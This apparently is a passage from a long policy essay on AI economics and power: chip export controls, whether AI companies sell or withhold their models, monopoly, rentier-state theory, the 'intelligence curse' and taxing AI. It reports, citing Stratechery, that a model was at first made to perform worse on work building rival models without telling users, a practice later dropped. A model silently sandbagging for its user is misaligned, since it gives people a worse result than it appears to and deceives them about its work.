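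All these positions can weaken, because the leader could learn to make what it now buys, and Leicht accepts that no bottleneck lasts forever. But trying to become independent can weaken a country faster. If it shuts out American AI to protect its own companies, its other firms lose a valuable input and then need protection too. The country also ends up with a second-rate version of what the leader already has, which the leader has no reason to buy.

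Leicht's advice requires followers to trust a supplier that has already cut them off. In 2026 the Trump administration used its export control powers in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, effectively ending global access to Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. In a June interview with Tom Reed, Leicht said that a country would have to build its own frontier model to be certain of access. A group of allied democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years, plus around $100 billion for each six months of delay. They would need perhaps 3 million advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and would probably have to start with American AI coding tools. Since the United States could withhold both, Leicht doubts the project will happen.

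How much a country loses by being a few months behind depends on what it uses AI for. In the interview, Leicht gave the example of a new material that is discovered in the United States a few months before it is discovered in Europe. If a factory takes 24 months to turn the material into a product, the delay hardly matters. In hacking or financial trading, where one side's AI competes directly against the other's, being slightly worse can mean losing every time.

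### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. This is the clearest current case of a leading country giving up sales to stay ahead. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, described one aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries. China deliberately makes its best commercial AI available to its military, so the United States could not sell chips to ordinary Chinese companies without also helping the military.

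The companies involved lose a lot of sales. In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia then forecast sales of $45 billion for the next quarter and said they would have been about $8 billion higher without the requirement.

The government has not always been willing to bear this cost. It later decided to let China buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, this policy gives China advanced chips that it could not otherwise get and helps it build better frontier models. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits to Chinese companies.

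Chinese companies have found many ways around the controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how they used large numbers of weaker chips, which was inefficient but worked. The controls also relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data with each other, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a chip well beyond what the controls were meant to let China's factories make. Other companies bought chips through intermediaries or rented them. The Chinese AI company iFlyTek, for example, used restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

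Renting chips abroad was legal under the export rules. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs the controls, concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its Kimi K3 model. He also said Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

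A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 limits such rentals. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So these five countries face new limits mainly because their data centres could serve China.

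BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and that the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. This fits Snidal's reasoning, since the government is trying to hold back one rival while selling to nearly everyone else. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but after protests from industry and allies, the government announced in May that it would not enforce it. The November rule formally repealed most of it. Forethought expected companies to resist like this, and the effort it thinks a leader would need is much larger than a licensing system for chips.

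Early reports suggest that the new rule will slow Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect. American AI companies were also cracking down on distillation at the time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any delay.

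Four years of controls have slowed China without stopping it from building models close to the frontier. A delay of several months would do little to secure American dominance if factories and robots take years to build, but it could be decisive if Kokotajlo is right about the speed of progress. The controls also give China reason to expect less trade in future, which Copeland considers dangerous. If China expects to lose American chips for good, it has less to lose from a confrontation. It also has more reason to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, the United States will have less to withhold.

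## Whether AI companies gain more by selling their best models or keeping them

The US government had to restrict chip sales to China because Nvidia wanted to sell there. AI companies are just as keen to sell access to their models. That could change once a model can do everything a customer does, because the model's owner might then earn more by running the same kind of business itself.

### When an owner licenses an invention

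Economists have studied this choice as a licensing problem since Kenneth Arrow's work on invention in 1962. The owner of an invention earns fees by licensing it but loses profit if the buyers become stronger competitors, so the owner licenses it when the fees are larger than the lost profit. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found in 1985 that a firm with one rival may license a small improvement but keep a large one to itself.

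Suppose two firms make the same product for $60 a unit, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Each firm chooses how much to make, given what the other makes. One of them then finds a cheaper method, which it can keep to itself or license to the other for a fixed fee. The table shows profits before any fee.

| Cost with the new method | Owner's profit if it keeps the method | Rival's profit if the owner keeps it | Each firm's profit if both use it |
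|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 400 | 100 | 278 |
| $10 | 2,025 | 0 | 900 |

If the method cuts the cost to $50, the rival would pay up to 178 for a licence and the owner would lose 122 by granting it, so they can agree on a fee. If it cuts the cost to $10, the owner could have the whole market by keeping the method to itself. It would then lose 1,125 by granting a licence, and the rival would pay at most 900, so they can't agree on a fee.

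Most of an AI company's customers are not its competitors, which makes selling more attractive. Suppose a company earns 100 by keeping its best model for its own products. If it sells access to 50 firms for 3 each, it collects 150, but a few of them use the model to compete with it, and profit from its own products falls to 60. Its total is still higher, at 210. But if the model improves enough that the company could run all 50 businesses itself and make 5 from each, those businesses would earn it 250, more than the 210 it made by selling access.

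| Strategy | Profit from own products | Fees | Profit from running customers' businesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Sell access | 60 | 150 | 0 | 210 |
| Keep the model and run the 50 businesses | 100 | 0 | 250 | 350 |

The company has to take over more than 22 of the 50 businesses before this beats selling. Customers may also know their trade well enough to earn more from the model than the company could. If each could afford a fee of more than 5.80, the company would do better to sell.

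If a competitor sells an equally good model, the company's own profit falls to 60 whether or not it sells too, so withholding its model no longer protects that profit. Selling is then worthwhile at any fee above the cost of serving customers. The 50 firms can also use the competitor's model to defend their businesses, which makes taking them over less profitable.

### What stops AI companies from replacing their customers

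Running thousands of businesses would take a lot of capital, and AI companies have already promised most of theirs to suppliers of computing. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). But it had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). About half of that falls due by the end of 2030, so the company needs customers' money soon.

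Computing power is scarce too. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. Computing power that runs an in-house law firm can't also serve paying customers. But scarcity doesn't always favour selling, because a company may have a better use for its computing power. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Research may therefore be the use most likely to displace customers, at least for now.

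Customers also have records, skills and relationships that an AI company lacks. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a business analysis, quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, advising companies to build AI systems that learn from their work, and to keep that knowledge when they switch models. Nadella also warned that the public would not accept a few models taking all the value. Microsoft has an interest in this view because AI companies could replace much of the software it sells.

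Stratechery expects them to try, because interchangeable models earn little, while a company that deals directly with users is much harder to replace. It also expects AI companies to want their customers' data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days. Anthropic says it uses this data only for safety and won't train models on it, but Stratechery suspects the company eventually will. Customers who share that suspicion can buy from another supplier if one is available.

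Regulation slows entry in other industries. A bank needs a licence, and a drug needs clinical trials even if a very good model designed it. Anthropic has nevertheless started designing drugs. Its protein specialists used the Mythos 5 model to speed up parts of the work about tenfold, and found strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets, which they are investigating themselves. Anthropic is also helping six outside organisations develop medicines, which makes it both a supplier to the drug industry and a possible competitor.

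### What selling has earned

Sales of access to AI models have grown fast. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). That was 45 percent more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and about 12 times as much as a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*). By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year.

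Profits are much less impressive. Dina reported that Anthropic made an adjusted profit in the quarter, which leaves out some costs, while 24/7 Wall St. put its operating loss at $567 million. Anthropic is still investing to increase sales, including $100 million to train 10,000 engineers, many at large firms such as Accenture and Morgan Stanley, to put its models to use.

Prices have fallen while the models have improved. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, then $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5 (Goldstein and Salib, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, 2026). Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview in April 2026, then $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). In September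 the company also cut by 75 percent its charge for rereading material a model has already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The newest models still cost more. Fable 5 was twice the price of its developer's previous flagship, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. But heavy users with subscriptions pay far less than list prices. Stratechery cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude tokens, or $14,000 worth from OpenAI's coding product. In Stratechery's view, the companies accept this partly because they want data on how people use their models. If so, customers get part of the discount in exchange for their data, and the discount could shrink once the companies have enough.

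### How quickly others catch up

A model is information, and information costs almost nothing to copy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) draws on Arrow and explains that when several sellers have the same information, competition pushes its price towards the cost of copying it, so a producer earns a return only by limiting who else can have it.

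AI companies sell answers while keeping the model on their own computers, much as the Chamberlens sold deliveries and hid the forceps. But customers can use those answers to train a similar model of their own, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale distillation attempts, and when its filters detect one, an older model answers instead of Fable 5.

Competitors can also catch up by training their own models. Goldstein and Salib argue that developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, consistently match the best models of six months earlier. One reason is that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. At that rate of improvement, matching it would have cost about $16 million by the end of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek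 reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which was much better than GPT-4. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure leaves out research costs, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 does too.

Their other reason is that performance rises slowly with computing power. If a thousandfold increase in computing power doubles performance, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets about 80 percent of the leader's performance. A customer who wants letters translated may not notice the difference. The leader can charge a high price only for tasks that the free models can't do, and the set of those tasks changes every few months.

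There is no precise measure of the gap in late 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models as good as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Anthropic was urging others to prepare for such models, but its forecast is close to Goldstein and Salib's six months.

### The models that companies have held back

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software, instead of putting the model on general sale. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, and the company promised them up to $100 million in free usage. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than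 15 countries.

A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with filters that pass risky requests to an older model. Only approved partners got Mythos 5, which has some of these filters removed. Security teams and life scientists can now apply to use its successor, Mythos 5.2.

The safety reason for this was strong. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in one test to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. OpenAI also gives only approved researchers and partners unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking abilities.

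There were also commercial reasons for a limited release, since it saves scarce computing power and a model too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. Stratechery accepts that the cautious release was justified, though it sympathises with people who dismiss the warnings as marketing. Anthropic is unlikely to have mainly wanted to protect its lead, because it gave the model to Google, which builds competing models, and kept it from the public for only about two months.

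The continuing restrictions are harder to judge. Stratechery predicts that Anthropic will increasingly offer its models' abilities through its own specialised products while restricting direct access, and will give safety as the reason. Anthropic's Claude Security already runs on Mythos 5.2, while competing security firms need Anthropic's approval to use that model. The arrangement also makes sense on safety grounds, because a product that only finds and repairs flaws is harder to misuse than the model itself. How readily Anthropic approves competing security firms would be better evidence of its motives than its statements.

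The restriction that safety alone explains least well is a limit on using Fable 5 to build other advanced models. According to Stratechery, Anthropic at first made the model perform worse on such work without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, and said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy and now openly reroutes such requests to an older model. Because the limit depends on what users are trying to build and not on how careful they are, it fits a desire to avoid competition at least as well as a concern for safety.

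Blocking distillation also serves both safety and commercial purposes. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic says, and it takes customers from the original. Stratechery argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety claims, and that this is more worrying than cynicism because sincere belief can justify almost any increase in the company's power.

Governments can also keep a model off the market, as the United States temporarily did with Fable 5. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes concerns that officials could use export controls to punish companies as well as to reduce risks.

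Companies need time to test a model after training it, and can use it for their own research in the meantime. But waiting loses revenue if competitors are close behind. If a company's lead lasts nine months, a two-month delay gives up more than a fifth of the time in which it can charge a premium. Holding a model back longer than testing requires makes commercial sense mainly if using it privately extends the lead, which a company might expect from AI that builds better AI.

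### Whether one company could dominate

Competition has so far made it costly to withhold a model and hard to charge much for an old one. Whether it will last is disputed. A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of supplying a given quantity. AI seems to fit, since training a model costs a lot and answering one more question costs very little.

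Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They describe a company that spends about $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving its users, and takes in more than $10 billion. Five equal firms sharing $10 billion of revenue could each train their own model and break even. But this works only if prices stay well above the cost of serving users. A 2024 article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking reported that, according to some observers, the leading companies were barely covering that cost. If competition keeps prices that low, some of these companies may not survive.

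The sums are also much larger now. Anthropic's computing commitments are about 11 times its yearly revenue at the October rate. Only part of that is a cost of entering the market, since much of the computing will serve customers, but a newcomer would still have to find chips and investors on a similar scale. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition but expected such economies of scale to concentrate the market. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* made a similar forecast.

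A company could also gain a monopoly if its users generate data that improves its model, which then attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less than it used to, because companies now improve models largely by having them practise on problems in virtual environments built by engineers. Stratechery agrees that models improve through practice, but considers real use the most valuable source of that practice. If Stratechery is right, the company with the most customers has an advantage that its competitors can't simply buy.

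The record so far favours Goldstein and Salib. Google invented the architecture behind today's models and had far more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, but both overtook it. The lead remains narrow. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 70 percent on a coding test, against 66 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business tasks, Gemini beat Fable by 54 to 51. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that regulators have found no lasting market power despite years of looking.

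### What buyers would keep under a monopoly

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a powerful foreign supplier. Suppose a firm there pays workers 100 for a job that AI can do at a cost of 20, and the workers could earn 60 elsewhere. If suppliers compete, AI costs the firm 20. The firm and its customers save 80, the workers lose 40, and the country gains 40. A single supplier can charge up to 60, because at any higher price the firm would rehire the workers. At 60, the firm and its customers save 40, which only offsets the workers' losses, so the whole gain goes abroad.

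In the full model, the country can end up poorer than before AI, because firms that adopt AI ignore its effect on other people's wages and the money leaving the country. The supplier can charge a fixed fee for access on top of a fee for use. Fixed fees discourage new firms from entering, so consumers have fewer products to choose from. If the government caps only one kind of fee, the supplier raises the other.

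Workers can lose their jobs to AI and then be hurt again when the supplier raises its price. In the example, AI replaces the workers completely at any price below 60, so raising the price of AI from 20 to 59 makes what they buy more expensive without restoring any jobs.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds a different effect in a model where a country builds its own AI and replaces workers gradually. A monopolist charges more and supplies less, so AI spreads more slowly and the workers it competes with lose less of their pay. Total output is lower, which leaves less to redistribute. In both models, a monopolist keeps selling because that is how it makes money, but both leave out the option of using the AI to take over its customers' businesses.

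A company could also set a price other than the most profitable one. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that a firm valuing public welfare as well as profit should charge close to what the AI costs to run. A firm mainly worried about job losses should at first charge more than a profit-seeking one, especially if its AI might replace low-paid workers.

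## Why rulers need workers, taxpayers and public consent, and what AI changes

Competition protects an AI company's customers. Few citizens can move to another country, so their protection depends more on rulers needing taxes, workers and soldiers, and fearing revolt.

### Taxpayers who can hide their income or leave

A ruler who needs revenue has most reason to please the taxpayers who can most easily avoid paying. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien made this argument in 1985 to explain why European monarchs gave some of their subjects a say in policy. Suppose a landowner and a merchant each earn 100 a year. Land can't move, so the ruler can take 60 from the landowner and leave just enough to keep the land in use. The merchant could earn 70 abroad, so the ruler can take at most 30. If the ruler sets up honest commercial courts worth 10 a year to the merchant, the merchant will stay and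 pay up to 40. The ruler gains as long as the courts cost less than 10 a year. A similar favour to the landowner would bring in nothing, because the landowner already pays as much as possible.

A ruler with oil income can do without taxes. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for countries such as Iran that regularly received large sums from abroad for their oil, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in 1987. A government that lives on such income hands out money instead of collecting taxes, so its people have little to withhold from it. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the theory, people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can spend its wealth on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Norway and Oman are exceptions, since both spent heavily on their people.

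AI would change whose income a government needs to tax. If a few AI companies earned most of a country's taxable income, it would matter little to the government whether wage earners could hide theirs. The companies could still bargain with the government, because they can move profits and new data centres abroad more easily than most people can emigrate. A government that depended on them might offer them cheap electricity, light regulation and influence over policy.

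Cheaper surveillance would also make income harder to hide. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, published a simple model in which people can earn A in the open economy or a smaller amount, B, in the informal one. The ruler can take all open income in tax, but only a fraction θ of informal income. Nobody believes a promise of low taxes, so everyone works informally and keeps (1 − θ)B. If B is 6 and θ is 0.5, each person keeps 3 and the ruler gets 3 from each. If surveillance raises θ to 0.9, each person keeps 0.6 and the ruler gets 5.4.

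### Workers and soldiers

A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to educate its people. Leaving interest aside, schooling pays for itself if

t × E > C

where C is what the schooling costs the government, E is how much it adds to a person's lifetime earnings, and t is the share of earnings that goes in tax. Suppose schooling costs $100,000 and adds $500,000 to earnings, and the tax rate is 30 percent. The government gets back $150,000. If AI cut the extra earnings to $200,000, the government would get back only $60,000.

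Health care and roads can pay for themselves in the same way. A country that relies on a mass army has another reason to look after its people, because it needs soldiers who are healthy and willing to fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies whose investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

AI would lower E, and autonomous weapons would reduce the number of soldiers a country needs. Spending on skills could fall before AI can do the work, since firms and families have less reason to pay for training in work they expect AI to take over. But if wages keep rising for a long time, as they do in some versions of Restrepo's model, schooling may remain worth its cost.

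The need for labour can't be the whole explanation, because governments also spend a great deal on pensioners. But Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that Americans see Social Security and Medicare, the main programmes for retired people, as benefits that workers have earned. This protects the programmes from cuts. People who had never held a job would find it harder to claim that they had earned such benefits.

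### The fear of revolt

Rich elites have sometimes given the vote to poor people who were then likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that these elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises.

In their model, a fraction λ of the population is poor. Each poor person owns an amount of capital hᵖ, which includes land and skills, and H is the average amount per person in the whole country. After a revolution the poor share all the country's capital, but the upheaval destroys part of it and leaves only a fraction µ. If the elite offers nothing, the poor gain by revolting when

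µH / λ > hᵖ

Suppose 80 percent of people are poor and earn 10 a year each, while the elite earn 160 each, so average income is 40. If µ is 0.4, a revolution gives each poor person 0.4 × 40 / 0.8 = 20 a year, twice what they earn now.

The elite could tax everyone's income and share out the money equally. Suppose it can set a rate of up to 60 percent before people move their capital out of the taxed economy. At that rate a poor person keeps 4 of their own income and receives 24, which makes 28 and is better than a revolution. But the poor can organise a revolt only in some years, and in the other years the elite has no reason to pay. Let q be the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year. If the poor value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, payments made only under threat are worth as much to them as a steady income of

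28 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 18

where 18 is what they lose in a year without payments.

| Chance that a revolt is possible in a given year | Steady income worth as much as payments under threat | Income after a revolution | What prevents a revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 15 | 20 | Giving the poor the vote |
| 4 in 5 | 25 | 20 | Payments under threat |

Once poor people can vote, they are the majority of voters and set the tax at 60 percent every year, so they no longer rely on a promise. In this example, the elite can avoid giving them the vote only if a revolt is possible in more than about half of all years. A well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote, because its constant pressure makes promises of payment believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare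 state. They corrected the paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), but the calculation here follows directly from the assumptions above.

British history fits the model in part. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Income inequality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. But the 1832 reform does not fit, because it left more than four fifths of British men without a vote. In the model, giving the vote to only a minority of the poor achieves nothing, since the elite still sets taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between politicians also played a part, especially in giving women the vote.

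*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) explains why elites might extend the vote even without a threat from the poor. Suppose only 100 rich people can vote, and politicians have 1,000 to spend. Spending it on clean water would be worth 15 to each person in the country, but a politician who instead gives nearly 20 each to 51 voters will win the election. Rich voters then get an average of 10 each, less than the water was worth to them, and none can count on being among the 51. If 1,000 people can vote, the same money gives a majority only about 2 each, so the politician who offers clean water wins. Most of the elite therefore gains by extending the vote. AI could weaken this motive if machines provided rich people with their own clean water, medicine and security, since public programmes would then be worth less to them.

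### What AI does to the chance of a successful revolt

Automation on its own makes revolt more attractive. If AI raises average income in the example from 40 to 400 while the poor still earn 10, a revolution would give each poor person 200 a year. Surveillance that only helps the ruler collect taxes also makes revolt more attractive. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' model, people revolt when µ is larger than (1 − θ)B/A. If A is 10, the rise in θ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this threshold from 0.3 to 0.06, because people have less to lose.

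But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every attempted revolt succeeds, which is the assumption that AI threatens most. If a revolt succeeds with probability s and failed rebels lose everything, it pays only when

s × µH / λ > hᵖ

Before AI, a revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. With an average income of 400, a 5 percent chance is enough. To be safe, a ruler would need automated surveillance and weapons good enough to bring the chance below 5 percent. Owners who could shut their machines down remotely would also lower µ, because rebels would capture fewer working machines.

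Surveillance could also make chances to revolt rarer, which lowers q. As long as some chances remain, a lower q makes the elite's promises less believable and gives the poor more reason to insist on the vote when they can revolt. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again, because it is hard to exclude people who already have political parties. Automated police might make that much easier for a ruler.

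### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine combine rulers' need for taxes, work and consent into one argument about AI. They start from the idea that powerful actors look after ordinary people because those people either bring in money or affect who stays in power. Technology companies, for example, offer engineers high salaries and free laundry because competitors want to hire the same engineers.

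Drago and Laine think that AI able to do most work is more like oil than the steam engine. Like oil, it takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and governments control it, and its owners can earn rents without many workers. As AI becomes cheaper than people, companies stop hiring. Governments then collect less from wages and more from AI companies, so they gain little by educating people or supporting them between jobs. People without wages also lose the influence their money gave them. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but the government has no financial reason to fund schools.

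They also suggest that a government's growing reliance on AI companies for revenue would be an early sign of the curse. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A rich country whose budget depended on AI companies to that extent would have the incentives of a rentier state.

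Drago and Laine expect these incentives to be stronger than those created by oil. Oil can run out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to run the government and the army. AI keeps improving and could do those jobs too.

The comparison with oil depends on AI earning rents. If competition keeps pushing prices down, AI companies may never make enough profit to fund a government the way oil funds Saudi Arabia's. But competition would not protect people's wages, and the rents could go instead to the owners of the chips, land and energy that every AI company needs.

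### Losing influence without a hostile ruler

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that rulers are selfish. They argue that citizens influence a government openly, through elections, and less visibly, because it needs people to carry out everything it does. AI could weaken the second influence even where elections continue.

Governments could come to depend less on their people if workers stopped providing much tax revenue, or if the army and police were automated. A government can't treat its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, such as to fire on a crowd. Obedient machines would remove both limits, and better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they began.

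The legal system also depends on human judgement. Officials decide how strictly to apply a rule, and judges decide what it means. If AI drafted, interpreted and enforced the law, the law could become so complicated that people would need help from another AI to challenge a decision.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to make these changes. Machines can work around the clock, and they don't take bribes or build up power of their own if they stay under control. A country that refused to use them might fall behind its military rivals. Citizens might welcome the results at first, since crime could fall and public services could improve. But politicians who relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, and to draft those laws, could end up with as little control as the voters.

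This argument is about the direction of change and doesn't include an estimate of its speed. Some of the leverage would last until automation was nearly complete. A government that has automated half its police still needs the other half to obey, although it could buy their loyalty more easily with fewer people to pay.

### Whether consumers, goodwill or votes would protect people

Needing customers doesn't give a company a reason to keep people's incomes up. If it gives someone $100 to spend on its goods, and those goods cost $60 to make, it gets the $100 back but is $60 worse off. Today companies pay wages because they get useful work in return. Drago and Laine expect more of the economy to go toward what powerful actors want for themselves, such as territory for governments or a colony on Mars for a billionaire. Mass-market companies would shrink as their customers became poorer.

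Goodwill may offer more protection, because a richer country can support its citizens with a smaller share of its output. If AI made an economy ten times as large, giving everyone today's average income would take a tenth of output. A ruler who cared only a little about citizens might pay that. Drago and Laine reply that a country that pays its people a basic income could fall behind competitors that do not. This risk would matter most if falling even slightly behind were dangerous, and much less for a country without serious rivals. But citizens can't enforce goodwill, and the next ruler may have less of it.

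While their votes still count, people in a democracy can elect a government that taxes AI, so they don't have to rely on goodwill. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments have responded to big economic changes before, with the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax in the early twentieth and value-added taxes later. Those governments still needed their people's work, so the precedents are stronger evidence about the next few elections than about a fully automated economy.

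Owners of AI may also accept taxes because they fear something worse. Dynan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that billionaires who oppose a good version of progressive taxation will get "a bad version designed by a mob". This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the elite, and this reason for accepting taxes disappears if the mob is no longer a threat.

### What a government could tax, and when

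About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). In a longer paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the two economists work out how much a government could raise from wages as capital takes a larger share of income. Korinek has an unpaid role on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. The most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

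(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. With an ε of 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Capital's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 1% |

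All US taxes now raise about 25 percent of GDP. Once capital's share of income passed 70 percent, no tax on wages could raise that share of GDP. The government might still collect as many dollars as it does now, because AI would also make the economy larger. If capital's share were 90 percent, the economy would have to be about 2.6 times its present size for that to happen.

The US government could gain from AI even without new taxes. Dynan and colleagues consider a case in which AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, employment falls by 6 percent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt is below official projections by 49 percent of GDP. The gap would be 94 percent of GDP if well-paid workers shared the extra income, because they would pay about 26 percent of it in tax, while owners pay about 15 percent. So AI need not cause a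 budget crisis, at least while most people still have jobs. Replacing lost wages would be much more expensive. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

As wages shrink, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. Owners of AI would pay when they spent their profits. The tax would not discourage them from investing, since they would pay the same rate whether they spent the money now or later. A tax of about 37.5 percent on consumption would replace all current US taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax AI services sold to consumers. At this stage, they would not tax the computers and robots that businesses use, because doing so would slow investment.

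Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on the tokens that AI companies charge for. At a 10 percent rate, a company would pay 10 cents on each $1 it bills a consumer. The customer's country would collect the money, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens. If they could not, the government would tax the company on a typical number of tokens, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. The first two methods don't work reliably yet, and none of this covers companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

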